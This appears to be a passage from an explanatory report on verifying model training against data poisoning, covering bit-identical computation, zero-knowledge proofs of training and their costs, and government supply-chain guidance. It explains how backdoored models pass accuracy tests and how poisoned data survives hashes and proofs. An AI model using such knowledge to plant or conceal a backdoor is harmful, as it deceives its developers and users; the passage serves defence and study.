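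Another option is to remove the rounding differences. With the software in *Verde* (2025), different graphics processors produce results that are identical to the last bit, so an attacker can't disguise changes as rounding differences. Large matrix multiplications take up to 30% longer. Several servers then run the same program, and a referee settles any disagreement. In total, this takes at least twice the original computation, but less than ten times as much.

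### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training can cover every step without the verifier having to replay any, so a trainer could not hide even four malicious steps. The trainer commits to the data and the weights by publishing short codes that fix both without revealing them, then proves that running the stated algorithm on that data gives those weights. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

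Producing such proofs is very slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the fact that training is long, each step depends on earlier ones, and randomness is used often. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million weights, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving the 100,000 steps that Turner and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would take about 2.8 years.

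Other designs are much faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives a time of under a second per step for zkDL, which runs on graphics processors, with a different network of the same size (10 million weights). But the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned has 1,300 times as many weights.

Proofs are closest to practical use in fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving a step took 16.8 seconds in the smaller of two configurations, and checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days.

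Liang and colleagues' own system handles models with up to 13 billion weights, and they estimate that proving the main operations at that size takes 131 seconds. However, it proves only a finished model's score on test data. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the data, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to the test. A backdoored model can still get a normal score, as on any ordinary accuracy test.

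### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance concentrates on the easier checks. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *AI Data Security*. It asks organisations to record where their data came from and every later change in a signed log that they can add to but not rewrite. The person who makes a change should sign it. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. They should also consider requiring suppliers to certify that the data and models they supply are free of known compromised data.

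The agencies admit that they cannot prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest trusting a web picture's caption only if the two appear together on many different sites. Organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid it for now.

Some of the advice is less suited to backdoors. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but this hardly helped in the experiments of Souly and colleagues and sometimes backfired in those of Clarke and colleagues. The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in a model's performance indicates an attack, while a gradual change indicates natural changes in its inputs, but a backdoor may not affect performance until someone uses the trigger.

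Agencies from eight countries released revised guidance on the AI supply chain in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, lists new advice to quarantine and test data before using them internally, and to test that models perform as expected. The full guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components and data sources.

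The guide also recommends reproducible builds, in which a supplier releases the components and instructions so that the buyer can rebuild the model and compare checksums. Few buyers could afford to rebuild a large language model, and the checksums would match only if the arithmetic were repeatable to the last bit. The guide states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but its case study names no affected model or organisation.

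### An honest run on poisoned data

According to the 2026 guide, hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made to the data before publication. Replays and proofs of training have the same limit. Suppose a developer takes the seed from an independent source, signs every file and proves every step, but the dataset contains 75 altered dog pictures like those of Turner and colleagues. The hashes match and the proof correctly shows that the prescribed program produced the weights from this dataset, but the weights contain the backdoor, and a verifier who repeats the whole run reproduces it.

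The records become useful once other evidence has led somebody to suspect a particular source. A log shows whether the model trained on a certain web page, and a repeatable run lets the developer retrain without one supplier's data while keeping the other settings the same.
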